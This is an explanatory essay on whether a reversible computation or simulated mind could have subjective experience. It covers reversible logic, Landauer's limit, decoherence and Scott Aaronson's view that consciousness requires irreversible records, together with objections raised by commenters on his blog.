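# Can a reversible computation or simulation have subjective experience?

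## What it means to run a computation backwards

A reversible computation is one that a machine can run backwards, step by step, from its result to its starting point. Computer scientists and philosophers have asked whether a mind that consisted of such a computation could have subjective experience, meaning that there would be something it is like to be that mind. The question matters for anyone who might one day be simulated on a computer, because an operator can stop a simulation, restore it to an earlier state, replay an hour of it, or undo that hour, and nobody can do these things to a living brain.

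Suppose a computer simulates a person for an hour. She reads a letter that upsets her, and then she makes tea. The operator then has the machine undo every step, from last to first, until its memory holds exactly what it held before the hour began. Nothing in that memory distinguishes the machine from one that stood idle. Did anyone have an experience?

In his 2014 talk *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considered a quantum computer that simulates your brain by applying some operation U, then applies the inverse operation, U⁻¹, to clear its working memory. The simulated brain might go through the same thoughts and feelings a second time, or the second experience might differ because it runs the other way in time. There might also be no experience at all, since U followed by U⁻¹ leaves everything as it was.

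How appealing each answer seems depends a good deal on what "running backwards" is taken to mean. People in this debate often confuse four different properties of a machine, only two of which an ordinary laptop has.

### Gates that lose information

A computation is logically reversible if no two different states of the machine ever lead to the same next state, so the later state always determines the earlier one. Sagawa (2017), in *Second law, entropy production, and reversibility in thermodynamics of information*, states this condition mathematically as the requirement that the computation be an injection, a map in which each output comes from only one input. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, meets the condition, but an AND gate doesn't, because it outputs 1 only if both input bits are 1, and an output of 0 could have come from 00, 01 or 10. If all four inputs are equally likely,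 they carry two bits of information and the output carries about 0.81, so each use of the gate loses about 1.19 bits.

The Toffoli gate computes AND without losing information. It takes three bits (a, b, c) to (a, b, c ⊕ ab), where ab is the product of a and b, and ⊕ is addition without carrying. The gate therefore flips c when a and b are both 1, and otherwise changes nothing. If c starts as 0, the third output bit is a AND b.

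| a, b | AND gate | Toffoli gate, with c = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The AND column contains three identical entries, while the entries in the Toffoli column are all different. The Toffoli gate is also its own inverse. Applying it twice adds ab to c twice, and since ab ⊕ ab is always 0, c returns to its old value. Sagawa shows that we can make any irreversible computation reversible in the same way, by keeping the input next to the output.

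Ordinary programs also lose information when they overwrite a variable or merge two paths, after which the machine's state no longer shows which path it took (Earley 2020, *Engines of Parsimony*). Earley requires a reversible process to rewind readily, one step at a time. Reconstructing the previous state by a roundabout method, such as restarting the program from the beginning and stopping one step early, is not enough.

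### Compute, copy, uncompute

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, noted in 1961 that a machine could save all the information it would otherwise discard, but he thought this only postponed the erasure until the memory filled up. In *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (1973), his colleague Charles Bennett showed how to avoid this erasure. The machine computes the answer while keeping a history of its steps, copies the answer to a blank part of memory, and then runs the computation backwards, which clears the history.

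Four bits are enough to show the procedure. The first two hold the inputs a and b, the third is working memory, and the fourth will hold the answer.

| Stage | State | With a = b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (a, b, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| Compute | (a, b, ab, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 0) |
| Copy | (a, b, ab, ab) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Uncompute | (a, b, 0, ab) | (1, 1, 0, 1) |

The computing step applies a Toffoli gate to the first three bits. The copying step flips the fourth bit if the third is 1, and copying is reversible here because the fourth bit was blank. The uncomputing step applies the same Toffoli gate again, which returns the working bit to 0. In a case this small, the machine could have written ab directly into the fourth bit. The method is useful in long computations, where thousands of intermediate values would otherwise accumulate.

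A machine can erase a long history tape without losing information because, as Bennett explains, the tape's contents are not random. Random data can only be erased irreversibly, but a history tape is redundant with the machine that wrote it, and the backward run uses that redundancy to blank the tape square by square.

If the machine skips the copying step, the backward run takes (a, b, ab, 0) to (a, b, 0, 0), and the answer disappears along with everything else the forward run produced. This makes the computation useless to an engineer. The same thing happens when the operator undoes the simulated woman's hour. If the machine included the copying step, the operator could keep her reply to the letter, but the memory would retain nothing else of the hour in which she wrote it.

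Bennett proved that the method works for any computation. The proof uses Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape divided into squares. If an ordinary one-tape machine takes ν steps, uses s squares and produces an output λ squares long, a reversible machine with three tapes can do the same computation in 4ν + 4λ + 5 steps. The factor of four arises because the reversible machine splits each original step into two simpler ones and runs each one forwards and backwards. Its tapes need s, ν + 1 and λ + 2 squares. At the end it holds both the output and the original input. It generally has to keep the input because several inputs may give the same output, and the output alone would not then be enough to reverse the computation. Vitányi points out in *Time, Space, and Energy in Reversible Computing* (2005) that Yves Lecerf had described reversible Turing machines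 in 1963, in a paper that few people noticed.

The main drawback is the extra memory, because the history needs about one square for every step. Bennett reduced this by cutting the job into segments, clearing each segment's history before starting the next and keeping only a snapshot of the machine's state at each break. With the best segment length, a job of ν steps on s squares needs about 2√(νs) squares of temporary storage. For a million steps on a thousand squares, that is about 63,000 squares instead of a million. To clear the snapshots as well, the machine has to reverse the entire segmented computation, so it performs every original step twice forwards and twice backwards. A simulated hour handled this way would be run four times, and anyone who thinks each run contains an experience has to count four experiences.

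Later methods use less memory but take longer. According to Vitányi, a second scheme of Bennett's needs memory proportional to s log ν and runs in time that grows roughly as ν to the power 1.58, while another method needs only a fixed multiple of s but takes exponential time. *Time and Space Bounds for Reversible Simulation* gives a range of tradeoffs between these extremes. With any of these methods, a logically reversible computer can simulate a person if an ordinary computer can.

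### Where the heat comes from

Under Landauer's limit, a machine that erases one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of energy into its surroundings as heat, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

In *Back to the Future*, Frank (2018) derives the limit from the reversibility of physics. The basic laws of motion never take two different detailed states of a closed system to the same later state, so information cannot vanish at that level. When a computer "erases" a bit, it moves the information into the surrounding matter, where it becomes entropy (information that nobody can track any longer) and appears as heat.

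Landauer's limit accounts for almost none of the heat that present-day processors release. In 2005, Vitányi put the heat released at about 10⁻¹⁷ joules per bit operation, a few thousand times the limit. Earley gives a much higher figure for conventional computers, around 10⁸ times the limit.

Physicists call a process thermodynamically reversible if one can restore its starting conditions and leave no effect on the outside world, which requires that the process produce no net entropy. Logical reversibility is a different property, and neither guarantees the other. A logically reversible program on today's chips still gives off heat. Conversely, Sagawa describes erasing a bit infinitely slowly, which releases exactly kT ln 2 of heat but produces no net entropy, because the surroundings gain as much entropy as the memory loses. *The (absence of a) relationship between thermodynamic and logical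 reversibility* adds that if one then reverses this thermodynamic process, the heat comes back and the memory is again as likely to hold 0 as 1, but the original value is gone, so the device has lost a bit with no net release of heat. According to *Overview of Information Theory, Computer Science Theory, and Stochastic Thermodynamics* (2019), the same erasing device can be thermodynamically reversible for one mixture of 0s and 1s but not for another.

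Bennett's example of a reversible process in nature is RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies genes from DNA into RNA. A high concentration of pyrophosphate, a by-product of the copying, would drive the enzyme backwards, so that it took the RNA apart, comparing each unit with the DNA before splitting it off. Cells instead dispose of their RNA with other enzymes, which break up the strand without comparing it with anything. This uses an extra kT ln 4 of free energy per unit, because each unit could have been any of four.

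Perfect thermodynamic reversibility is an idealisation. Bennett, quoted by Earley, calculated that in a computer made of colliding billiard balls, tidal forces from turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would randomise the balls' motion within a few hundred collisions. But Frank knows of no law of physics that stops engineers from getting ever closer to the ideal.

### Copies and superpositions

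Quantum theory describes an isolated system by a set of numbers called amplitudes, one for each alternative, such as a bit being 0 or 1. A system with more than one non-zero amplitude is in a superposition. The amplitudes change over time by unitary evolution, and every unitary operation U has an inverse U⁻¹ that restores the earlier amplitudes exactly. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative and cancel one another, as Aaronson explains in the Y Combinator interview *Scott Aaronson on Computational Complexity Theory and Quantum Computers*. Experimenters can detect a superposition by this cancelling, which is called interference.

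Bennett's copying step is harmless when every bit has a definite value: the inputs and the working memory return to their starting values whether or not a copy exists. With superpositions it can do damage. Take the four-bit example again, with b = 1 and with a in an equal superposition of 0 and 1. If the machine computes and uncomputes without copying, it ends in its starting state,

(|0,1,0,0⟩ + |1,1,0,0⟩)/√2.

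A standard operation on the first bit, the Hadamard gate, now makes the two contributions to the result 1 cancel, and a measurement of that bit gives 0 every time. If the machine copies the answer before it uncomputes, the final state is instead

(|0,1,0,0⟩ + |1,1,0,1⟩)/√2.

The working bit is back at 0, as before, but the fourth bit, which holds the copy, now differs between the alternatives. The two contributions to the result 1 go with different values of the copy, so they cannot cancel, and the measurement gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. To recover the original superposition, the operator has to undo the copy too. This is easy while the copy is a single bit inside the machine, but once somebody has read it, the operator would also have to reverse the changes that reading it made in that person.

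Copying destroys the interference only if the copy shows which alternative occurred. If b is 0, then ab is 0 in both alternatives, so the copy is the same in both and the interference survives.

Air molecules, stray light and the vibrations of nearby matter make such records all the time. Decoherence is the spread of information about a quantum system into its surroundings, after which its alternatives no longer interfere in practice. The system and its surroundings together still evolve unitarily. As Frank notes, the entropy appears to rise only when we leave the distant parts out of the description. Even decoherence therefore has an inverse in principle, but applying it would mean controlling every particle that carries some of the information.

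### Four properties of a simulated mind

A machine may be logically reversible, and it may also be physically reversible, meaning it produces no net entropy. Two other properties require no special hardware. A simulation is rewindable if the operator can restore a saved earlier state and discard what came after. It is exactly predictable if someone who knows the program, the starting state and the inputs can work out in advance everything it will do.

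| System | Logically reversible | Physically reversible | Rewindable from a saved state | Exactly predictable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation on an ordinary computer, with known inputs | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reversible program on today's chips | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reversible program on ideal hardware | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ideal isolated quantum computer | Yes | Yes | Not from a copy of an unknown state | Only the odds of each measurement result |

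Unlike a classical computer, a quantum computer can't be rewound by restoring a saved copy of an unknown earlier state, because the no-cloning theorem forbids copying an unknown quantum state. Its operator can still run the computation backwards by applying U⁻¹, the inverse of the unitary operation U that ran it forwards.

An emulation on an ordinary computer, the kind of simulated mind that people usually imagine, can be rewound and predicted, but it still gives off heat. If it erased 10¹⁸ bits a second, a rate assumed only for illustration, it would erase 3.6 × 10²¹ bits in an hour. Landauer's limit requires about 10 joules for that, roughly the energy needed to lift a kilogram by one metre. At Earley's factor of 10⁸, the real figure would be about a billion joules, or 290 kilowatt-hours. When the operator reloads the saved state, the machine overwrites what is left of the hour and releases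 a little more heat. The woman's memory of the letter is gone, but the room is warmer, and the motions of its air hold traces of the hour that nobody could ever read. On ideal reversible hardware, an uncomputed hour would leave no such traces.

Prediction works equally well on the ordinary machine. A second computer with the same program, starting state and inputs produces the same hour, so an operator who ran the second computer first could write down the woman's reply before she composed it. If the program took random numbers from a physical device, the operator would need a record of those numbers to predict more than the odds of each reply.

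The reversibility objection takes two forms, which depend on different properties in the table. The first holds that experience requires irreversible records, which are traces of events that no later process will or can undo. Aaronson's talk explores a proposal of this kind. On this view, a woman simulated on ideal reversible hardware would have no experience, even while the program ran forwards. The second form holds that a mind has no experience, or none that counts as having happened, if an operator can copy, replay or predict it exactly. This applies to the emulation on an ordinary computer, however much heat the processor gives off. Functionalists reject both forms because they hold that having a mind depends on how a system's states are related to its inputs, its outputs and one another. On their view, if the forward run had the right organisation, the letter upset the woman while the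 program ran, and nothing the operator does to the memory afterwards can change that.

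## The view that experience requires irreversible records

Aaronson suggested that any suitably organised matter can be conscious, provided that it participates fully in the arrow of time, the difference between past and future that shows in rising entropy, records and memory. He presented this as a middle course between two kinds of view. The philosopher John Searle attributes consciousness to the brain's "biological causal powers", and the physicist Roger Penrose attributes it to uncomputable effects of quantum gravity in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. Aaronson thought neither explanation much better than saying that God gave us souls. Many computer scientists, on the other side, hold that any computation of the right kind is conscious, wherever it takes place.

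On this view, a conscious system must produce irreversible decoherence as an intrinsic part of how it works. It must continually pick up microscopic fluctuations and amplify them into stable, large-scale records that others can copy.

A Geiger counter illustrates amplification. When an atom decays, it emits a particle that knocks electrons loose in a gas. Those electrons knock loose many more, producing a pulse that drives a click, which people hear and someone writes down. By then, the decay of one atom has left traces in so many particles of air, ink and brain that nobody could reverse them all.

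Aaronson hedged the proposal heavily. He saw no evidence that the brain is a quantum computer or processes information non-classically. He rejected the idea that consciousness causes decoherence, since trillions of decoherence events happen every second in stars and asteroids, where no one is present. He also did not think decoherence was sufficient for consciousness. Single quantum bits decohere, and he allowed that even a system that decohered and passed the Turing test, by conversing as a person would, might have no experience. He was trying to answer which systems are conscious, a question he calls the "Pretty-Hard Problem", and he left open why any of them are.

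He wasn't convinced of the view himself. He labelled the published talk as entertainment and said he defended the view mostly because he felt it deserved a hearing. One could try to derive the requirement for irreversible records from the felt passage of time, which seems connected to the second law of thermodynamics, but he knew of no such argument that persuaded him. He argued instead that this single assumption removes a whole collection of puzzles.

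### Why heat is not enough

If any irreversible trace counts as a record, the condition excludes almost nothing. A reader of Aaronson's blog remarked that nobody can remove from the universe every trace of what he does to a stapler, so even staplers seem to take part in the arrow of time. The emulation on an ordinary computer seems to take part too, because it gives off heat. If irreversible records were enough for experience, the woman simulated on that machine would have experience.

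The phrase "intrinsic part of its operation" is supposed to exclude her. A laptop's computation stirs up the air, but the jostling of the air's molecules doesn't alter the computation, because the voltages that stand for 0 and 1 don't depend on such small disturbances. Somebody who read the voltages would know all that matters about what the program will do next. Aaronson requires that the fluctuations be inseparable from the system's behaviour, so that the system has no clean digital abstraction layer from which an outsider could copy or predict it. His whole case against emulations on ordinary hardware depends on this second requirement. He considers it an open question whether brains meet it.

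The irreversibility requirement alone therefore counts only against unusual minds, namely those on isolated quantum computers or ideal reversible hardware, and those that arise in a universe where nothing lasting ever happens.

### The puzzles it would dissolve

Fully homomorphic encryption, first achieved by the cryptographer Craig Gentry, lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. A toy version can handle one addition. Suppose you want a stranger to add 3 and 5 without learning either number. You add the random numbers 40 and 71 to them and hand over 43 and 76. The stranger returns 119, and you subtract 111, the sum of your random numbers, to get 8. Real schemes are far more elaborate and can both add and multiply encrypted bits, which is enough to build any program.

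Aaronson credits his former student Andy Drucker with asking whether an encrypted simulation of your brain would produce your consciousness if the only decryption key were hidden in another galaxy. Everyone near the computer would see it turning meaningless strings into other meaningless strings. If the simulation would produce your consciousness, then a mind can be present where nobody within reach could detect it. Anyone who thinks it wouldn't has to explain why the location of the key matters.

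Under the proposed condition, an encrypted program on an ordinary chip has no experience because it amplifies no fluctuations into its behaviour. Engineers might let fluctuations in the hardware steer the simulation, but those fluctuations would arrive unencrypted and leak information, so the encryption "might no longer work", as Aaronson puts it. This second argument is weaker than the first, because a device could keep the leak small by encrypting each fluctuation as soon as it measured it.

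On Aaronson's condition, a simulation that someone runs and then perfectly reverses has no experience even during the forward run, so the backward run has no experience to affect. To reverse the simulation, the engineers must keep any trace of it from escaping. They would use quantum fault tolerance, which spreads each quantum bit over many particles so that the machine can correct errors without revealing the data. The machine still gives off heat as it corrects errors, but the simulated thoughts stay in the protected states and never decohere. Similarly, Aaronson says a computer that runs your brain three times and takes a majority vote, to guard against errors, could produce three minds only if the runs were tied to different sets of decoherence events.

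His strangest case adapts a thought experiment named after the physicist Lev Vaidman. You want to find out whether a package contains a bomb, which would explode if anyone queried it. You put a quantum device into a superposition of querying and not querying, with a small amplitude ε on querying. The probability of an outcome is the square of its amplitude, so with ε = 0.01 the chance of a query in the first round is 0.0001.

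You then repeat the step. If there is no bomb, nothing disturbs the superposition, and each round at first adds about 0.01 to the querying amplitude. If there is a bomb, an explosion would be a record of the query, so the amplitude can't build up. Each round either sets off the bomb, with probability 0.0001, or returns the device to its starting state.

| Rounds, with ε = 0.01 | No bomb: chance of finding the device in the querying state | Bomb: total chance that it has exploded |
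|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 50 | 0.23 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.01 |

After 100 rounds the two cases look very different, and the total risk is only 1 in 100. In general, 1/ε rounds at a risk of ε² each add up to a total risk of ε, so you can make the total as small as you like by using more rounds with a smaller risk in each.

Aaronson replaces the package with a subroutine that simulates your brain and answers a yes-or-no question, arranged so that a "yes" has the same effect as the bomb. If your answer is yes, about 100 queries are enough to communicate it, and yet the total chance that the simulation ever ran is about 0.01. Were you conscious only in that hundredth part of the quantum state, or was the whole system conscious? (A "no" gives no such economy, because the amplitude then builds up and the simulation runs in most of the state.)

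One reader suggested using this "Vaidman brain" to find out whether a policy would make people suffer, without making simulated people suffer in the process. Aaronson raised several worries. Someone would have to decide how small ε should be. Even at one in a billion, a simulation of ten billion people would have an expected ten victims. And if a mind counts in full wherever it has any amplitude at all, the procedure makes the suffering much worse, because the victims suffer 1/ε times instead of once, or 100 times in the example above. If Aaronson's condition for experience holds, these worries don't arise, because the procedure works only while the simulation stays coherent, and a coherent simulation would have no experience.

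A Boltzmann brain is an observer, complete with false memories, that forms by a chance fluctuation in the empty late universe and usually lasts for about one thought. The probability of finding one in any given region is extremely small, but if the late universe lasts forever, there will be infinitely many whose perceptions match yours, and you should then think it overwhelmingly likely that you are one of them. Participants at the workshop where Aaronson spoke disagreed about whether a cosmological theory should be rejected because it predicts Boltzmann brains. If a mind needs lasting records, Boltzmann brains have no experience, so you can't be one and the prediction is no reason to reject the theory.

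Aaronson says that Kim Boddy, Sean Carroll and Jason Pollack had reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They argued that the late universe settles into an unchanging state. Measuring that state might reveal a brain, but nobody is there to measure it, so nothing happens that could count as an observer.

Another reader then asked about larger Boltzmann fluctuations, which last long enough to amplify events and lay down records. Aaronson needed a second condition to exclude these. Besides citing Boddy and her colleagues, he said that the fluctuations a mind amplifies must be left over from the very early universe, which no late fluctuation could supply. *Can computers become conscious?*, his 2016 reply to Penrose, restated the view with this condition as part of the main statement. A conscious being must now amplify microscopic details that nothing has measured or recorded since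 the very early universe.

### Whether solved puzzles are evidence

The view resolves each of these cases by denying that the system has experiences. Many other conditions would do the same. For example, a requirement that conscious creatures have grown from an embryo would rule out experience in the encrypted brain, the reversed brain, the Vaidman brain and the Boltzmann brain, but hardly anyone would take that as evidence that embryos matter to consciousness.

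A commenter who signed as CS made a similar complaint on Aaronson's blog. CS was suspicious of an argument that declares one kind of situation impossible when the same problem also comes up in another. Puzzles about how to count observers also arise for biological brains kept in vats and fed false experiences, and irreversibility doesn't remove those. Aaronson agreed that they remain, but thought digital minds make matters much worse. You can avoid many such puzzles by refusing to treat yourself as a random draw from some wide class of people, but you can't reasonably exclude someone whose experiences are exactly the same as yours.

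Aaronson answers the charge that his condition is arbitrary. He says any line between conscious and unconscious systems must rest on objective facts that a third party could verify and that might plausibly matter morally. Otherwise people could use the same reasoning to declare that a disliked minority, or a visiting extraterrestrial, only simulates feeling. Searle's "biological causal powers" fails this test because Searle never says what physical difference the phrase refers to, whereas irreversible decoherence is at least a physical difference.

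That makes the condition a respectable candidate, but it isn't a reason to believe it. Solving puzzles supports a scientific theory when somebody can check the solutions, and nobody knows independently whether an encrypted brain or a Vaidman brain has experiences. The opposite assumption, that all of these minds are conscious, would also give tidy answers if one accepted its consequences. The observer-counting problems are the exception, because a theory that implies you are probably a momentary fluctuation undermines the evidence for itself. But a cosmologist can also avoid that result by changing the cosmology.

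Dan Haffey, another commenter, proposed an experiment that might test Aaronson's view. It would simulate people on an ordinary computer from infancy, in a world that has language but no talk of consciousness, to see whether they arrive at the idea of subjective experience by themselves. Aaronson accepted that if they wrote about it just as humans do, his view would be in serious trouble, because what he said about his own consciousness would then have no causal connection to his being conscious. If they never took an interest in the idea, that would support his view. He thought they would most likely talk as we do until they discovered that others could copy and rewind them, and that their opinions would then change in some way he couldn't predict.

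The experiment requires emulations of human minds, which nobody has built. It also couldn't isolate the effect of irreversibility, because a reversible machine and an ordinary one running the same program would produce the same words regardless of what either experiences.

### One photon and a mirror

In the first comment under Aaronson's talk, a reader called wolfgang raised the problem of degree. On this view, a large quantum computer that evolves in perfect isolation has no consciousness. The reader asked whether it would become conscious if a single photon escaped into space.

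Aaronson replied that decoherence was never meant to be sufficient, and that one photon surely wouldn't matter because it carries away only a few quantum bits of information. This is reasonable, since an escaped photon, like the copied bit in the earlier four-bit example, spoils only the interference between the alternatives it distinguishes. But if one photon is too few, either some larger number must be enough or consciousness must come in degrees as more information gets out. Another commenter, Daniel Freeman, preferred a scale to a sharp line, and Aaronson called this a fair reaction. Aaronson's 2016 restatement also gives no threshold for the number of records, the rate at which a system must make them, or their size.

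wolfgang came back with a harder case. Suppose that the computer has a channel through which enough photons can escape to make it conscious, and that a movable mirror stands at the far end. In one position the mirror sends the photons back into the machine, which restores perfect reversibility. In the other it lets them go. A radioactive device chooses the position with even odds. Is the machine conscious half the time, always, or in a superposition of conscious and unconscious?

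Aaronson chose none of these options. He said that if the experimenters could have restored reversibility, that is a sign that no consciousness was present, even when the photons escape.

This reply settles whether "irreversible" means that nobody ever reverses the process or that nobody could without breaking the laws of physics. A machine that could be reversed but never is would count as irreversible only in the first sense.

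| Case | "Never reversed in fact" | "Irreversible in principle" |
|---|---|---|
| The operator undoes the whole run | Fails | Fails |
| The operator could undo it but goes home instead | Meets the condition | Fails |
| A random device sets wolfgang's mirror | Meets it about half the time | Fails every time |
| The light escapes for ever and nothing could have stopped it | Meets the condition | Meets the condition |

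On the reading in the middle column, whether the simulated woman was upset by her letter would depend on what the operator decided to do after she had read it. Aaronson avoids this unpleasant consequence by choosing the other reading. But that reading sets a demanding standard, because people can imagine mirrors in many places, and the view then depends on which of those mirrors could really exist.

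### A mind in a sealed room

Luke Somers, a commenter on the same talk, described a system that is irreversible from the inside but reversible from the outside. Alice is a simulated person on a quantum computer. She is connected to a much larger part of the machine, called her Room, whose bits all start at 0. Whenever Alice performs an operation that would lose information, such as an AND, she takes a 0 bit from the Room and returns a bit that may be 0 or 1, as with the Toffoli gate. Alice's own state behaves like that of an ordinary irreversible computer, while the Room keeps the information she discards.

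If nobody cleans the Room, the blanks run out. Alice starts drawing 1s where she needs 0s, so her operations go wrong and she soon becomes confused or dies. Somers compares this to choking on waste heat.

After Alice has lived for a while, a quantum coin is tossed. Depending on the result, the machine either releases the Room's contents into outer space, which makes everything Alice did permanent, or runs Alice and the Room backwards to their starting state. There was only one sequence of events before the toss, so Somers thinks it makes no sense to call Alice conscious in one case and unconscious in the other. He concludes that a mind needs to export entropy to its immediate surroundings, but that what happens to that entropy afterwards is irrelevant.

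Aaronson didn't answer this directly, but what he said about the mirror applies. Somebody could have reversed Alice and her Room together, so she was unconscious whichever way the toss came out. That removes the inconsistency, but Alice's experience still depends, oddly, on the walls of her Room. She might be conscious if they leaked enough light but would not be if somebody sealed them, even though every operation inside her stayed the same.

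A commenter called francis raised a related objection, pointing out that decoherence depends on how one divides the world into a system and its surroundings. For example, Alice decoheres all the time if the system is Alice alone, but never if it includes her Room. Aaronson answered that the division isn't arbitrary, because physical forces act locally in space, so it is natural to divide things by position. But dividing by position still leaves open whether to draw the boundary around Alice or around the Room.

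Somers's local version seems more plausible as an account of Alice, but it gives up most of what made the original attractive. By his own account, an encrypted brain can be conscious, and so can a brain that people simulate by passing letters. In a universe that returns to order by chance, a random fluctuation with somewhere to put its entropy can also be conscious, so the problem of Boltzmann brains returns. A simulated person whom the operator later uncomputes still had experiences during the forward run. The local version therefore leaves the old puzzles unsolved, and the argument that the view solves them supports only the stricter version.

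### Light that never comes back

The stricter version requires something truly irreversible in nature, which quantum theory alone doesn't provide. francis noted that experimenters who gain better control over a system's surroundings can recover coherence that had seemed lost, and inferred that irreversible decoherence reflects a lack of control rather than a fundamental fact. Aaronson agreed completely.

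Members of his audience pressed him on this point during the original talk. If a perfectly reflecting boundary enclosed the solar system, everything inside would evolve unitarily, and the traces of each event would spread out, bounce back and eventually recombine, infinitely many times. No record would be permanent, so on this view nobody inside would ever be conscious.

A universe can have such a boundary naturally. In anti-de Sitter space, a model universe with a negative cosmological constant (roughly, a negative energy of empty space), light that travels outwards reaches the edge and returns. Since 1998, astronomers have had evidence that our own universe is heading towards the opposite case, de Sitter space, in which the constant is positive and space expands ever faster. Most light that leaves the earth now will pass beyond a horizon from which nothing can return, and nobody can catch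 up with it first.

Aaronson finds the source of irreversibility here, because some of the traces that decoherence leaves of your actions soon travel toward the horizon at the speed of light. He notes that the physicists Raphael Bousso and Leonard Susskind had explored a similar idea as a way to define when a quantum measurement has taken place. When the mathematician Gil Kalai asked whether this meant a breakdown of quantum mechanics, Aaronson answered that the theory holds without exception, but that the region any one observer can ever reach is an open system, which loses information across its edge.

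An advanced civilisation might surround the earth with mirrors, and on the strict reading the mere possibility is a problem for the view. Aaronson accepted that his view would be wrong if aliens could turn the earth into a closed system without doing anything invasive to our brains, even if they never did so. He expected that any real mirrors would disintegrate or leak long before the light inside them had restored the original state, and he invited his readers to check this with a calculation. The claim that human records are irreversible in principle thus depends partly on how good a mirror anybody could ever build.

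Aaronson would not conclude that we are all unconscious if cosmologists found the cosmological constant to be negative. He called that inference stupid. The right conclusion would be that the condition had failed, and in 2016 he again said that a different cosmology would falsify this picture. It is to his credit that he names an observation that would refute him. But we know that we are conscious before we know anything about the cosmological constant, so we would give up the condition if it implied that we were not. A defender then has to explain why the simulated woman, whose machine differs from us only in failing the condition, should not get the same benefit of the doubt. Aaronson partly answers this in a reply to one critic, where he took it as clear that you and I are conscious, but as far from clear that we would still be conscious if someone could copy, predict and reverse us.

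### Waiting for the far future

To be sure that a being met the condition, you might have to look billions of years ahead to see whether the light that carried off its records ever came back. Even Aaronson found this consequence hard to accept, but he thought it tolerable because consciousness presumably plays no causal role in the fundamental laws of physics, so the laws don't have to refer to the future. He made the same defence in 2016, and added that the problem would be fatal if anyone needed to know which beings were conscious in order to answer an ordinary physical question.

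How serious this problem is depends again on which reading of "irreversible" we use. If the condition is that nobody could ever reverse the records, then the shape of the universe already determines whether it is met, though we would only find out in the far future. If instead the cosmological constant might change sign one day, as Aaronson allows for the sake of argument, then the answer is not yet determined. Whether a person's toothache hurts today would then depend on what happens to the universe later.

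The defence protects physics but does little to support the theory of consciousness. It is also hard to reconcile with Aaronson's own demand that the line between conscious and unconscious systems rest on facts a third party can verify, since nobody can verify what a photon will do in ten billion years.

Several people who heard Aaronson's talk suggested avoiding this problem by making the condition relative to an observer. On this version, if aliens were running our whole universe as a reversible simulation, they should not regard us as conscious, but we should still regard one another as conscious, since the aliens' powers would make no difference to anything we could ever observe. Aaronson was happy to accept this and said it hardly mattered to him which version one used. The relative version needs no horizon or distant future, because it depends only on what one party can do to another.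 But it no longer concerns experience in the sense of there being something it is like to be a system. The simulated woman can be reversible to her operator and irreversible to her neighbours in the simulation. It is much harder to see how her distress over the letter could be real for the neighbours and absent for the operator, because any distress would be her own experience.

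## The view that a mind that can be copied, replayed or predicted lacks experience

Requiring irreversible records doesn't by itself rule out an emulation on an ordinary computer, but the computer's operator can copy and replay the simulated woman and predict what she will do. Some people think a mind that can be treated this way has no experience, or at least isn't anybody in particular. Aaronson bases his case on the limits quantum theory places on copying a brain. Andrew Knight (2020), in *Relativistic Implications for Physical Copies of Conscious States*, argues from special relativity that nobody could copy or repeat a conscious state.

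### Why nobody can copy an unknown quantum state

The no-cloning theorem takes only a few lines to prove. Suppose a machine could copy any quantum bit onto a blank one. It would turn |0⟩ into |0,0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1,1⟩. Quantum operations act separately on each alternative in a superposition, so if the bit starts as (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, the machine must produce

(|0,0⟩ + |1,1⟩)/√2.

Two real copies of the bit would instead have the state

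(|0,0⟩ + |0,1⟩ + |1,0⟩ + |1,1⟩)/2.

The machine's two bits always match when measured, while two real copies would differ half the time. So a machine that copies 0s and 1s correctly fails to copy superpositions.

The no-cloning theorem applies only to unknown quantum states. Someone who knows how to prepare a state can prepare a thousand systems in it. The theorem also implies that no measurement can fully reveal an unknown state, since whoever learned the state could then make copies.

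The no-cloning theorem applies to laptops as well as brains. Nobody can copy a laptop's exact quantum state, but people copy its files every day, because the files don't depend on the exact state of each particle. The theorem can rule out copying a mind only if the mind depends on its exact quantum state.

### What an outsider can read

A laptop has what Aaronson calls a clean digital abstraction layer. This is an approximate, large-scale description of a system that meets three requirements:

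- An outsider can obtain it, at least in principle, without destroying the system.
- Together with knowledge of the surroundings, it predicts very accurately what the system will do.
- Quantum uncertainty enters it only as random noise with well-understood statistics.

Aaronson thinks a Geiger counter clearly has such a layer. Two counters pointed at identical sources click at different moments, but a physicist can calculate the odds of any pattern of clicks, and those odds are the same for both. We can treat the noise as an external input to the counter. An emulation that takes random numbers from a physical device also has the layer.

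Aaronson leaves open whether an animal brain has a clean digital abstraction layer, a level of detail that can be copied and is enough to predict behavior. The wiring of the neurons, the strengths of their connections and the rough levels of their chemical messengers might be enough to predict what a person does. A copy might also need details such as the configuration of the sodium channels in each cell, which nobody could read without destroying the brain. He imagines testing this with nanobots that move through people's brains and make copies. If the copies then predicted the originals very well, apart from small differences due to quantum chance, this would show that brains do have such a layer.

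Without the layer, a brain might be unpredictable in an unusually strong sense. The economist Frank Knight distinguished uncertainty with known odds from uncertainty with unknown odds. If you draw a ball from an urn of 50 red and 50 black balls, you can't tell which colour you will get, but you know the odds. If you don't know the mixture, you don't know the odds either. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Aaronson used the term "Knightian freedom" for physical unpredictability of this second kind, which probabilities can't fully describe.

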